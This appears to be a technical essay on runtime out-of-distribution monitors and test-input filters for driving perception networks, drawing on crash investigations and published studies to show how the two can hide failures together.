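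The road, the hour and the speed were part of Uber's test conditions, so this failure was inside the planned domain. No component had broken, so it is the kind of hazard the standard ISO 21448 covers. A validity filter would probably have kept a scene with a person and a bicycle on a dark road. But a generator that assumed people cross only at crosswalks would never have produced one, so the team also has to check which attributes its generator can vary.

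The most recent case, a investigation that is still open, concerns visibility. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Tesla had started removing radar in mid-2021 and had added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded and warn the driver. This software is a kind of runtime monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

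NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first phase of the agency's investigation, which identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began to develop an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

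On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage of its procedure, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not concluded that the system has a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing the distance driven in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes there may be more such crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data kept it from identifying them consistently. The case therefore shows that drivers met these conditions on public roads, but how often the system failed in them is still unknown.

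The investigation was still under way in October 2026. That month, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported another crash, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, seriously injuring two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played any part. If this account is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if it woke him. Any fallback that relies on a person has this weakness, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

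A filter would probably discard tests that imitate glare, fog or dust unless the training data already contained many such pictures. NHTSA is asking Tesla for this kind of evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and disengage. These delays lengthen the stopping distance in the example above. The letter also requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density for each figure where Tesla has it. A developer that had deleted its fog tests as out-of-distribution could not supply the figures for fog.

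## How a runtime monitor turns failures into rejections

Unlike a tester, a car's runtime monitor has no labels to check outputs against, so it has to judge each output from indirect signs, such as the network's confidence or how unusual the picture is. Because these signs are imperfect, every practical monitor accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones.

### From a score to an action

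Most monitors compute a score for the current input and compare it with a threshold. If the score is on the wrong side, the monitor rejects the network's output and triggers the fallback.

The cheapest score is the network's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number v for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

P(j) = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ)

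*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) tests a monitor that computes the score A = 1 − max P(j), where P(j) is the softmax probability of class j, and accepts the classifier's output if A is below a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.3 and a classifier produces the numbers 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car. Softmax converts these to a 94% probability of pedestrian, so A is 0.06 and the monitor accepts the answer. If the numbers are 2, 1.5 and 1, the probability of pedestrian is only 51%, so A is 0.49 and the monitor rejects the answer.

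The researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then tested them with photographs from another collection mixed in. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the monitor rejected 26% of the added ones for one network. When they improved that network's training by using altered pictures and adjusting the size of the training steps, the monitor rejected 42%. Improving the network therefore also improves this kind of monitor, though more than half of the added pictures still got through. Some of the added pictures showed the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so no monitor could have separated the two collections completely.

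Other monitors measure distance. They record the network's features, the values in one of its inner layers, for the training pictures of each class, and check how far a new picture's features are from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − μ) S⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ),

where z is the new picture's list of features, μ is the average list for a class, and S records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are unrelated, each difference simply counts in standard deviations. Suppose two features both average 5 for pedestrians, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and a new picture scores 7 on both. The differences are 4 and 1 standard deviations, so D is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1.

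A reconstruction error can also serve as the score, as in SelfOracle, whose developers set the threshold from the share of normal pictures they are willing to reject. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) avoided the need for a separate autoencoder by attaching a second decoder to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained this decoder to rebuild the picture from the network's features. All their training pictures showed simulated streets at dawn. The errors on new dawn pictures overlapped with those on pictures of ten other conditions, including fog, rain and night, so a single picture was not enough to tell dawn from the other conditions. Averages over 50 pictures separated the two groups completely. At five pictures a second, however, 50 pictures take ten seconds. A car at 25 metres per second travels 250 metres in that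 time, almost twice the distance that the car in the fog example needed to stop.

Monitors average over time because even a low rate of mistaken rejections adds up. At ten frames a second, a monitor that mistakenly rejects 1% of frames does so 360 times an hour. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) fixes the average time between false alarms and looks for the method that detects a real change soonest. Requiring fewer false alarms usually means slower detection. The monitored network predicts how other road users will move, so the car can measure the network's errors a moment later by observing how they moved. The car can't check a pedestrian detector's errors this way.

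A rejection helps only if the fallback is safer than the output it replaces. Suppose the network in an emergency brake misses a pedestrian and the monitor rejects its output, "no pedestrian". If the fallback is to brake, the car stops for the pedestrian, but it also stops on an empty road whenever the monitor rejects a correct "no pedestrian". If the fallback is to leave braking to the driver, the car does what it would have done without a monitor, unless it also sounds an alert. This second fallback does little for missed pedestrians, but it helps prevent braking when the network detects a pedestrian who isn't there.

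### Missed errors and needless rejections

Two rates describe how well a monitor separates wrong outputs from right ones:

missed-error rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

needless-rejection rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

A stricter threshold lowers the missed-error rate and raises the needless-rejection rate. A monitor that rejects everything has a missed-error rate of 0% and a needless-rejection rate of 100%, and these rates are reversed for a monitor that accepts everything.

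*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures this trade-off for its runway detector on ordinary test pictures. The researchers tested a check on the network's output as well as the checks on the aircraft's position and the picture's appearance. To build the output check, they collected the network's last-layer values for correct detections on the training pictures, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. The check rejects a detection whose values fall outside the boxes. The study gives its results as shares of all pictures, which the table converts into the two rates.

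| Monitor | Missed-error rate | Needless-rejection rate | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Position check | 77% | 20% | 20% |
| Appearance check | 80% | 19% | 20% |
| Output check | 80% | 8% | 18% |
| Position and output checks | 63% | 25% | 18% |
| All three checks | 52% | 39% | 18% |

Adding checks reduces the number of missed errors, but the monitor then rejects many pictures. All three checks together reject 41% of the pictures and miss 52% of the errors, compared with 59% if the monitor rejected the same share at random. The network is still wrong on 18% of the pictures that remain. The output check is the most selective, since it rejects 11% of the pictures and catches 20% of the errors, about twice as many as random rejection would.

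### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The appearance check does poorly on ordinary pictures because it looks for unusual inputs, and most of the network's errors there occur on pictures that look normal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by the wrong outputs they reject. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

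D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer for x. The ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set and accepts every input inside it. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. The scope belongs to one particular network, so the ideal monitor changes whenever the developers retrain it.

Testers can apply this definition directly by comparing outputs with labels, without choosing a cutoff for OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures step by step, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any of these steps could count as the start of OOD. At the first step, a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would discard four right answers for each wrong one.

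The researchers then tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They paired each of three sets of familiar pictures with nine unfamiliar sets and ran two networks on every pair, for 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar sets contained new kinds of object, altered versions of the familiar pictures, or adversarial examples. Since the researchers knew which set each picture came from, they could simulate a detector that always told familiar from unfamiliar correctly. With new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the pictures were altered or adversarial, and it also rejected many correct answers.

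The 7% probably understates the problem in real use, because it depends on the share of unfamiliar pictures in the test. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar pictures wrong, as the paper's network did on CIFAR-10, and every picture of a new kind of object wrong. If half the pictures show new objects, the perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one in 100 does, 10,000 pictures include 100 errors on new objects and about 624 on familiar ones, so the detector catches 14% of the errors.

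Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unfamiliar pictures or on finding the network's errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which uses boxes like those in the landing study, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar pictures. They improved it slightly by drawing the boxes only from training pictures that the network classified correctly, which raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. The share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

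Reconstruction error has the same problem. Sämann and Gross found that it could separate dawn from other conditions, given enough pictures, but could not by itself predict how accurately the network had labelled a picture. Among the unfamiliar pictures, accuracy tended to be slightly lower when the reconstruction was better.

For pedestrian detection the problem is worse, because when the detector misses a person, there is no detection whose confidence a monitor could check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, address this by training a monitor on the detector's failures. They ran a widely used object detector on about 64,000 photographs of people and labelled each picture according to whether the detector had missed anyone. Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. Training makes the two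 sets of features more similar for pictures where the detector found everyone and less similar for the others.

Every monitor was set to needlessly reject 5% of the pictures. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in new photographs. It found 65.1% to 65.5% in the pictures that three standard OOD detectors accepted, and 84.5% in those that the new monitor accepted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the OOD detectors were not trained on failures. A simpler monitor with the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7%, so most of the gain probably comes from the failure labels and the extra features. Some of it may also come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is more likely to miss someone, but a car in a city can't stop for every crowd.

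A monitor can also check how the network uses the picture. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) computes attention maps for a network that steers a simulated car. An attention map shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. When the car drives well, the important pixels lie mostly along the edges of the road, but before a failure they tend to scatter into the background. The monitor predicted up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, up to three seconds in advance, and did about 30% better than SelfOracle. Its advantage was greatest for failures caused by faults that the researchers had planted in the network. SelfOracle checks only the camera picture, which can look normal even when a badly trained network leaves the road.

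### The critique of confidence and distance scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that the popular scores cannot reliably find even unfamiliar inputs. A confidence score measures how unsure the network is about which of its labels to choose, and a distance score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats.

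To demonstrate the problem with using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5.

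A better distance measure may not solve this, because the features themselves can lack the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier on features from both kinds of picture, which no real monitor could do in advance. For difficult unfamiliar pictures, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95, even with a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet. Using only the most informative features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar collection were worse for others, so developers would have to know what the car will encounter before they could choose the features.

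Confidence scores had similar problems. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Confidence was also low for familiar pictures that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct.

However, this last result counts against a monitor only if the monitor is meant to find unfamiliar inputs. A monitor meant to catch errors should flag a photograph that the network is likely to mislabel. Guérin and colleagues' standard therefore avoids only half of the critique of confidence scores, since a confident wrong answer gets past the monitor under either standard.

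Two common remedies also have drawbacks. Developers can add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It then classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Developers can instead train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of outliers. In one experiment this improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by over 10%. A car needs that accuracy in rain, so this training might improve the monitor's results while making the car perform worse.

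### OOD detection as one layer

The errors a monitor learns from may not resemble those the car meets later. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on six kinds of unfamiliar picture, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, using the threshold they had set on ordinary photographs. In accepted pictures, the person detector found 34.2% of the people on average, compared with 29.1% without a monitor and 32.8% with the best OOD detector. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, but its results table contradicts this. On sketches and handmade figures, an OOD detector did better than their monitor. In bad weather, the most relevant condition for a car, their monitor did best, at 71.4% compared with 66.1% without a monitor.

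The landing study gives an engineering reason to combine monitors. It runs the position check first, then the appearance check, and runs the output check after the network has processed the picture. The position check applies simple rules to measured quantities, so engineers can verify it. The appearance check does not use the network, so errors in the network's inner layers cannot affect it. But the output check relies on values that a damaged picture has already disturbed.

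The results on corrupted images support this reasoning. The output check caught only 6% of the network's errors under the strongest noise and 21% under the strongest defocus blur. The appearance check caught every error in both cases. On ordinary images the output check was more useful, because it caught nearly as many errors with less than half as many needless rejections.

When mild noise or medium fog damaged the pictures, the appearance check also rejected most of those that the network still got right. The researchers accept this because they consider such damage rare in practice. Faulty cameras may be rare, but fog is common at some airports.

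They also report that the gains from the three checks nearly add up, and take this as a sign that the checks complement one another. On the ordinary pictures, three independent checks with the same individual rates would together catch about 51% of the errors and needlessly reject 40% of the correct outputs. The actual checks catch 48% of the errors and needlessly reject 39% of the correct outputs. So the checks do reject different pictures, but combining them does not make them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the needless rejections are still too frequent for safety-critical systems.

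### Four requirements for a monitor

A monitor is often a machine-learned component itself, although its job is to check another one. Cheng and colleagues argue that it therefore needs even stricter engineering than the network, and that good average scores on benchmarks do not supply this. They propose four requirements:

1. The monitor accepts only inputs inside the ODD.
2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
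3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below a chosen limit ε.
4. If the network is uncertain about an input, the monitor rejects it.

Only the requirements on the ODD and on uncertain inputs bind the monitor itself. If A is the set of inputs it accepts, O the ODD and K the set on which the network is certain, they amount to

A ⊆ O ∩ K.

The requirements don't say how O and K relate, so a team can check A against each separately. The monitor must reject a clear-day input inside the ODD if the network is uncertain about it, and a snowy road outside the ODD even if the network is certain about it.

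It is hard to test whether the monitor accepts only the inputs it should. The network's own confidence can't establish that it is certain, because that confidence can be high even when its answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest running the network on many slightly altered copies of the same input and checking whether the answers agree. They would then use statistical tests on a large sample of real recordings, including some from outside the ODD, to support the claim that the monitor accepts only what it should. The team also needs evidence about the error rate among accepted inputs. If the limit on that rate, ε, is 0.0001, the team would need about 30,000 independent accepted inputs without an error to be 95% confident of meeting it. The landing system made errors on 18% of the pictures that all three checks accepted, which is far above such a limit.

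A monitor that rejects everything satisfies all four requirements. Its accepted set is empty and so lies inside both O and K, and the system never gives a certain answer that could be wrong. Counting every "uncertain" as correct also assumes that a safe fallback is always available. A team therefore needs at least one more requirement, which limits how often the monitor may reject inputs.

### Results on driving data

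In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) closed this gap by assuming two requirements for a network that labels street scenes. Its error may be at most 15%, and it must still label at least 50% of the pixels. For each class, they divided the number of pixels the network labelled correctly by the number that either the network or the human labellers assigned to that class. The error is 1 minus the average of these fractions.

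One experiment tested a monitor on three networks trained on Cityscapes. The monitor used each network's 19 class scores as features to compute every pixel's Mahalanobis distance from the training data for its predicted class, and rejected pixels that were too far away. The table shows how many pixels the network that did best on unfamiliar data could still label with an error of at most 15%.

| Test pictures | Error without a monitor | Pixels labelled within the 15% limit |
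|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | Under 0.1% |

The monitor worked well where the network was already fairly accurate but failed where it was most needed. On the BDD100K images, the team would have had to raise the error limit to 28.6% for this network to label half of the pixels. For another network, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the error because the monitor discarded more correctly labelled pixels than mislabelled ones.

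Differences between the datasets make the comparison harsh. Some BDD100K cameras do not face forwards, and A2D2 splits certain classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so some errors may be disagreements about labels. However, the researchers adjusted the range of thresholds separately for each image, which a moving car cannot do, so a real monitor would probably do worse.

Henriksson and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into parts and testing each one against such requirements. If the network fails in one part, the team can retrain it or add a monitor. If neither works, the team should remove that part from the ODD.

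## How the test filter and the runtime monitor interact

Teams can use the same kind of detector to filter their tests and to monitor the network while it runs. Stocco and Calzana built SelfOracle to run in a car, where an alarm prompts the driver or an automatic procedure to bring the car to a safe state. Riccio and Tonella later used it to decide which generated images to count as valid tests.

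The runtime monitor and the test filter should treat borderline scores in opposite ways. The monitor should reject a borderline picture, because accepting a wrong output can cause a crash, while rejecting a right one leads to a warning or a needless stop. The filter should keep the picture, because a useless one wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while deleting a useful one may remove the only record of a real failure. A team that uses the same detector and threshold for both will treat borderline pictures wrongly in one of them.

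### Four outcomes for a failure

When the network gives a wrong output for an input, the filter either keeps or deletes the test, and the monitor either rejects or accepts the output, so there are four outcomes.

| | Monitor rejects the output | Monitor accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps the test | The team sees the failure. In use, the car relies on its fallback. | The team sees the failure. In use, the car acts on the mistake. |
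| Filter deletes the test | The team does not see the failure. In use, the car relies on a fallback that nobody has tried on this input. | The team does not see the failure, and in use the car acts on the mistake. |

If the filter keeps a test and the monitor rejects the network's output, the network has a weakness, but the system as a whole may handle the input safely. The team still has to check that the fallback works and that the car won't need it too often. If the monitor accepts the output instead, it has missed an error. This is the strongest evidence against the system that a test generator can produce, if the expected label is right and the input could occur in use.

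People who call discarded failures false alarms mostly have in mind failures that the filter deletes and the monitor rejects. These are harmless if the fallback is safe. The dangerous failures are those that the filter deletes and the monitor accepts, because neither the testers nor the car will notice them. Let T be the set of inputs that the filter keeps and A the set that the monitor accepts. The dangerous cell holds the failures in

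A \ T,

the part of A that lies outside T. It is certain to be empty only if A ⊆ T, which means that the filter keeps everything the monitor would accept.

Some published results show how large this cell can be, although the researchers were comparing detectors and did not put one in a car. Suppose a team filters its tests with DAIV and monitors the network with SelfOracle. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, DAIV accepted 51 of 100 house numbers altered by DeepXplore, and SelfOracle accepted 99. The filter would therefore delete at least 48 tests that the monitor accepts. The human assessors agreed on 68 of the 100 pictures. Among these, DAIV rejected 31 that people could read and SelfOracle rejected one, so at least 30 readable pictures fall in the dangerous cell. About four in five of the readable pictures still showed the seed's digit, so roughly 24 would be true failures.

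The result depends on which detector does which job. Dola and colleagues trained a VAE and PixelCNN++ on the same handwritten digits, and PixelCNN++ rejected every digit that DLFuzz had altered. If PixelCNN++ is the filter and the VAE is the monitor, the filter discards all these tests, but the monitor accepts between 54% and 64% of them for three of the networks and over 99% for the fourth. If the detectors swap jobs, the monitor rejects all these digits, so the dangerous case, where the filter discards an input that the monitor accepts, never occurs for them. However, the car would then switch to its fallback for many digits that people can read easily.

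### The gap between two thresholds

The dangerous cell can also appear when the filter and the monitor use the same score s. If the filter's threshold is θ_F and the monitor's is θ_M, the filter deletes an input and the monitor accepts it when

θ_F < s ≤ θ_M.

For SelfOracle's driving pictures, the average reconstruction error was about 0.038. Suppose the testers set the filter at the 95th percentile of the training errors, which is 0.056 on the fitted curve, and the car's engineers set the monitor at the 99.9th, which is 0.076. The filter then excludes pictures with errors between about 1.5 and 2 times the average from testing, but the monitor still lets the car act on them. Even in ordinary driving, 4.9% of pictures fall in this gap, or about 1,760 an hour at ten frames a second.

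In unusual conditions, the filter deletes many more pictures that the monitor would accept. If light rain raised every picture's error by 60%, the filter would delete 60.4% of the rainy pictures and the monitor would reject 16.8%. The car would therefore act on the 43.6% that only the filter catches, although the testers had removed all pictures like them.

Each threshold looks reasonable to the people who choose it. Testers want few unreadable pictures, so they set the filter low. Drivers would not tolerate a monitor that rejects 5% of ordinary frames (1,800 an hour), so the engineers raise its threshold until it rejects 0.1% (36 an hour). If different groups choose the two thresholds, they may never compare them.

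Stocco and Calzana's driving experiments give a rough measure of how many failures can fall into such a gap. They marked 526 stretches of simulated driving, each about three seconds long, that came shortly before a car crashed or left the road. For several kinds of autoencoder, three of which are in the table, they counted how many of these stretches set off an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of normal images, and again when it allowed 1%.

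| Detector | Alarm at both thresholds | Alarm only at 5% | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 294 | 111 | 121 |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 314 | 67 | 145 |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 58 | 236 | 232 |

If a team filters its tests at the 5% threshold and monitors the car at the 1% threshold, 111 of the 526 stretches (21%) fall between the two thresholds with the VAE, and 236 (45%) do with the deep autoencoder. The filter would delete the record of these approaching crashes, and the monitor would not warn of them. The comparison is inexact because a filter works on single pictures, not stretches of driving.

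Newer monitors' detection rates fall as much when their thresholds become more tolerant. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor for automated driving that learns from its own mistakes. Before that learning, in highway scenes where another car cuts in, it detected 48.9% of the unsafe frames at a threshold that rejected 5% of the safe ones, but only 25.0% at a threshold that rejected 1%. At intersections where the car has to turn across traffic, the detection rate fell from 64.8% to 25.2%.

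When researchers have used SelfOracle as a test filter, they have set it looser than the runtime monitor. Riccio and Tonella let it reject only 0.01% of the training pictures, a looser setting than either of the two Stocco and Calzana used for driving. Failures that the filter accepts but the monitor would reject stay in the test set, which takes up review time but hides nothing. A team could easily make the mistake of setting the filter stricter than the monitor, but these studies don't document a case of it.

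The test filter and the runtime monitor can disagree even with equal thresholds if the monitor averages over time. SelfOracle compares its threshold with the average error of several recent frames, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm. Suppose it averages five frames and both thresholds are 0.065. If low sun raises one frame's error to 0.10 while the other four have the usual 0.038, the average is 0.050. The monitor accepts the frame, but a filter that scores single pictures would delete it. If the car instead drives into fog that raises the error to a steady 0.08, the average passes the threshold only at the fourth foggy frame. At ten frames a second and 25 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres during the three foggy frames that the monitor accepts.

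### The same detector in both places

If a team uses the same detector as both the test filter and the runtime monitor, with the same threshold and no averaging, the monitor rejects exactly the inputs that the filter deletes. The team might then reasonably say that the deleted failures don't matter because the car would never act on them.

This is a good answer for wrong outputs, but it leaves the rejections untested. Every test that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, so the team will measure a needless-rejection rate of zero and the fallback will never run. In the experiments by Stocco and Calzana, the VAE at its 5% threshold raised needless alarms in 4.6% of the stretches under normal conditions, and in 11.9% of those where rain, fog, snow or darkness changed the scene but no crash was near. A team that had filtered out those scenes would discover the higher rate only after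 release.

The monitor may also reject many correct outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that an OOD monitor can reject images the network handles well, because its decision does not depend on how robust the network is. A team that used the same monitor to filter its tests would delete the images that reveal these mistaken rejections.

Stocco and Calzana describe needless alarms as uncomfortable for the driver but not dangerous. Whether they are dangerous depends on what the car does when the monitor rejects an input. If it brakes on a busy road, another car could run into it after any needless rejection. The team therefore needs to test what happens under the conditions that cause rejections, but the filter has removed those conditions from the tests.

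The number of rejections also changes over a system's life. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), while the relation between an input and its right answer, p(y|x), stays the same. A worn camera mounting can cause it, and so can driving at night with a network trained on daytime pictures. Suppose an ageing camera raises every reconstruction error by 20%. A monitor whose threshold of 0.065 initially rejected 1% of ordinary frames would then reject about 6.6%, or almost 2,400 an hour instead of 360.

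The engineers might respond with a software update that raises the monitor's threshold by 20%, to 0.078. The rate returns to 1% for the old cameras, but cars with new cameras also get the update, so their monitors now accept pictures with errors between 0.065 and 0.078, which the testers deleted. The update has recreated the dangerous cell, and the team will not notice unless it reruns the deleted tests. Retraining the detector on new data can cause the same problem.

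### Errors that come from shared data

Even a separate monitor may not be an independent check. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) observes that recent monitors for learned classifiers all draw on the training data, unlike older safety monitors, which apply rules. The usual test filters also draw on the training data. If the data are wrong or incomplete, the network, the filter and the monitor can all fail on the same input.

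Suppose the people who labelled a set of street pictures often missed pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. The network learns to output "no pedestrian" for such scenes. Because the training data contains many of them, the monitor accepts the output and the filter keeps the pictures. If a generator starts from one of these pictures, the expected output is also "no pedestrian", so the test passes. The failure is in none of the four cells because no test recorded it. The team would need new labels or another sensor to find it.

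Shared data also make it wrong to multiply failure rates. Imagine that the network is wrong on 10% of the pictures from some rare condition, and that the monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar pictures in a separate test. A team might conclude that the car acts on a mistake in 10% × 10% = 1% of these pictures. The correct calculation is

P(missed error) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong).

The pictures the network gets wrong may be the very ones that resemble the training data in some misleading way, so the monitor may accept half of them. The rate would then be 5%, five times the estimate.

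In the box-drawing monitor that Guérin and colleagues tested, the network's mistakes can get into the monitor through the training pictures. Their classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training pictures wrong, and the features of these pictures tended to lie far from those of other pictures in the same class. A box that stretches to include them will also accept new pictures that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. Leaving such pictures out raised the share of errors the monitor caught by only two percentage points, so most of the weakness shared by the network and the monitor has other causes.

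A filter and a monitor built from the same data can still disagree. On the altered house numbers, DAIV and SelfOracle disagreed on almost half the pictures. On ImageNet, both accepted everything. A team using one as the filter and the other as the monitor would therefore have no dangerous failures, meaning those the filter discards and the monitor accepts, but its monitor would never reject anything. A team can't infer the number of dangerous failures from how it built the detectors, so it has to run both on the same failures and count.

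### An illustration with a million inputs

The deleted tests can matter even when most of a system's inputs are ordinary. Suppose that out of a million inputs in use, 990,000 are ordinary, 9,000 are inside the ODD but rare in the training data, such as the child on SMIRK's country road, and 1,000 are outside the ODD.

| Kind of input | Inputs | Wrong outputs | Errors the monitor catches | Missed errors |
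|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 198 (20%) | 792 |
| Inside the ODD, thinly covered | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 450 (50%) | 450 |
| Outside the ODD | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 450 (90%) | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,390 | 1,098 | 1,292 |

If the filter keeps only the tests that resemble ordinary inputs, it deletes tests for kinds of input that make up only 1% of the inputs but account for 500 (39%) of the 1,292 missed errors. These inputs are about 60 times as likely as ordinary ones to end in a missed error. Nearly all of the 500 errors are inside the ODD, where the car is supposed to work.

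The share depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Missed errors | Share where the filter deletes tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,292 | 39% |
| Monitor catches 80% of errors on thinly covered inputs | 1,022 | 23% |
| Monitor catches only 20% of them | 1,562 | 49% |
| Thinly covered inputs are a tenth as common | 893 | 11% |
| Network is wrong on only 0.01% of ordinary inputs | 579 | 86% |

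The filter does little harm if the thinly covered inputs are rare enough, but if the network becomes very good at ordinary inputs, most of the remaining danger comes from inputs like those in the deleted tests. The team cannot tell which of these rows describes its system without testing the monitor on the unfamiliar inputs.

The filter also makes the monitor look less effective than it is. The monitor catches 46% of the errors over all the inputs but only 20% on the ordinary tests that remain, so the team might decide that it is not worth using. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures that would reveal the difference. Safety gain compares the monitored network with the network alone, and residual hazard compares it with a perfect network, both across the whole ODD. If every error counts the same, the monitor in the example has a safety gain of 648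 errors and a residual hazard of 1,242 per million inputs. On the filtered tests, the team would see a gain of only 198 and a hazard of 792.

Improving the monitor on thinly covered inputs also causes few needless rejections for each extra error caught. Suppose a change to the monitor catches ten percentage points more of the errors on one kind of input and rejects 1% of the correct outputs there. On ordinary inputs, this catches 99 more errors and rejects about 9,900 correct outputs, or 100 for each error, while on thinly covered inputs it catches 90 more errors and rejects 81 correct outputs. A single threshold can't be stricter for only one kind of input, so the team would need a better score or an extra check for the rare conditions, and it needs examples of those conditions to develop either.

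The table counts every error the monitor catches as harmless. If the fallback fails in one case out of 20, about 55 of the 1,098 caught errors still lead to harm, slightly more than the 50 missed errors outside the ODD. The fallback runs only on rejected inputs, so a team whose filter has deleted those inputs also cannot measure this number.

### Changing the expected output to "reject"

Testers delete pictures with no right label because they have nothing to compare the network's answer with. They avoid this problem if they test the network and the monitor together, as *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* does, because the combined system can also reject an input. Cheng and colleagues count a report of "uncertain" as a correct output and require the monitor to reject anything outside the operational design domain (ODD), so every generated input has an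 expected output.

| Input | Expected output | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, and a person can label it | The right answer, or "reject" | The monitor accepts a wrong answer |
| Nobody can label it, such as a picture through a mud-covered lens | "Reject" | The monitor accepts any answer |
| Outside the ODD | "Reject" | The monitor accepts any answer, even a right one |

The team also needs a limit on needless rejections. It can measure these rejections on inputs inside the ODD that people can label and the network gets right.

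The team can then use the filter to sort the tests instead of deleting them. They run the monitor on every failure that the filter would have removed, which takes machine time but no reviewer. Failures that the monitor accepts belong in the dangerous cell if they are real, so reviewers should look at those pictures first. In the driving example with the VAE, the lower threshold flagged 405 of the stretches before a crash, and the monitor at the higher threshold accepted 111 of them, so reviewers would start with about a quarter of the flagged stretches. They would check whether each picture has a clear label and could occur in use, and if both are true, fix the network or the monitor.

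A sample of the failures that the monitor rejects is still useful for testing the fallback. The team also needs deleted pictures that the network got right, to measure how often the monitor would reject correct answers under unusual conditions. Test generators usually discard these too, since they keep only failures.

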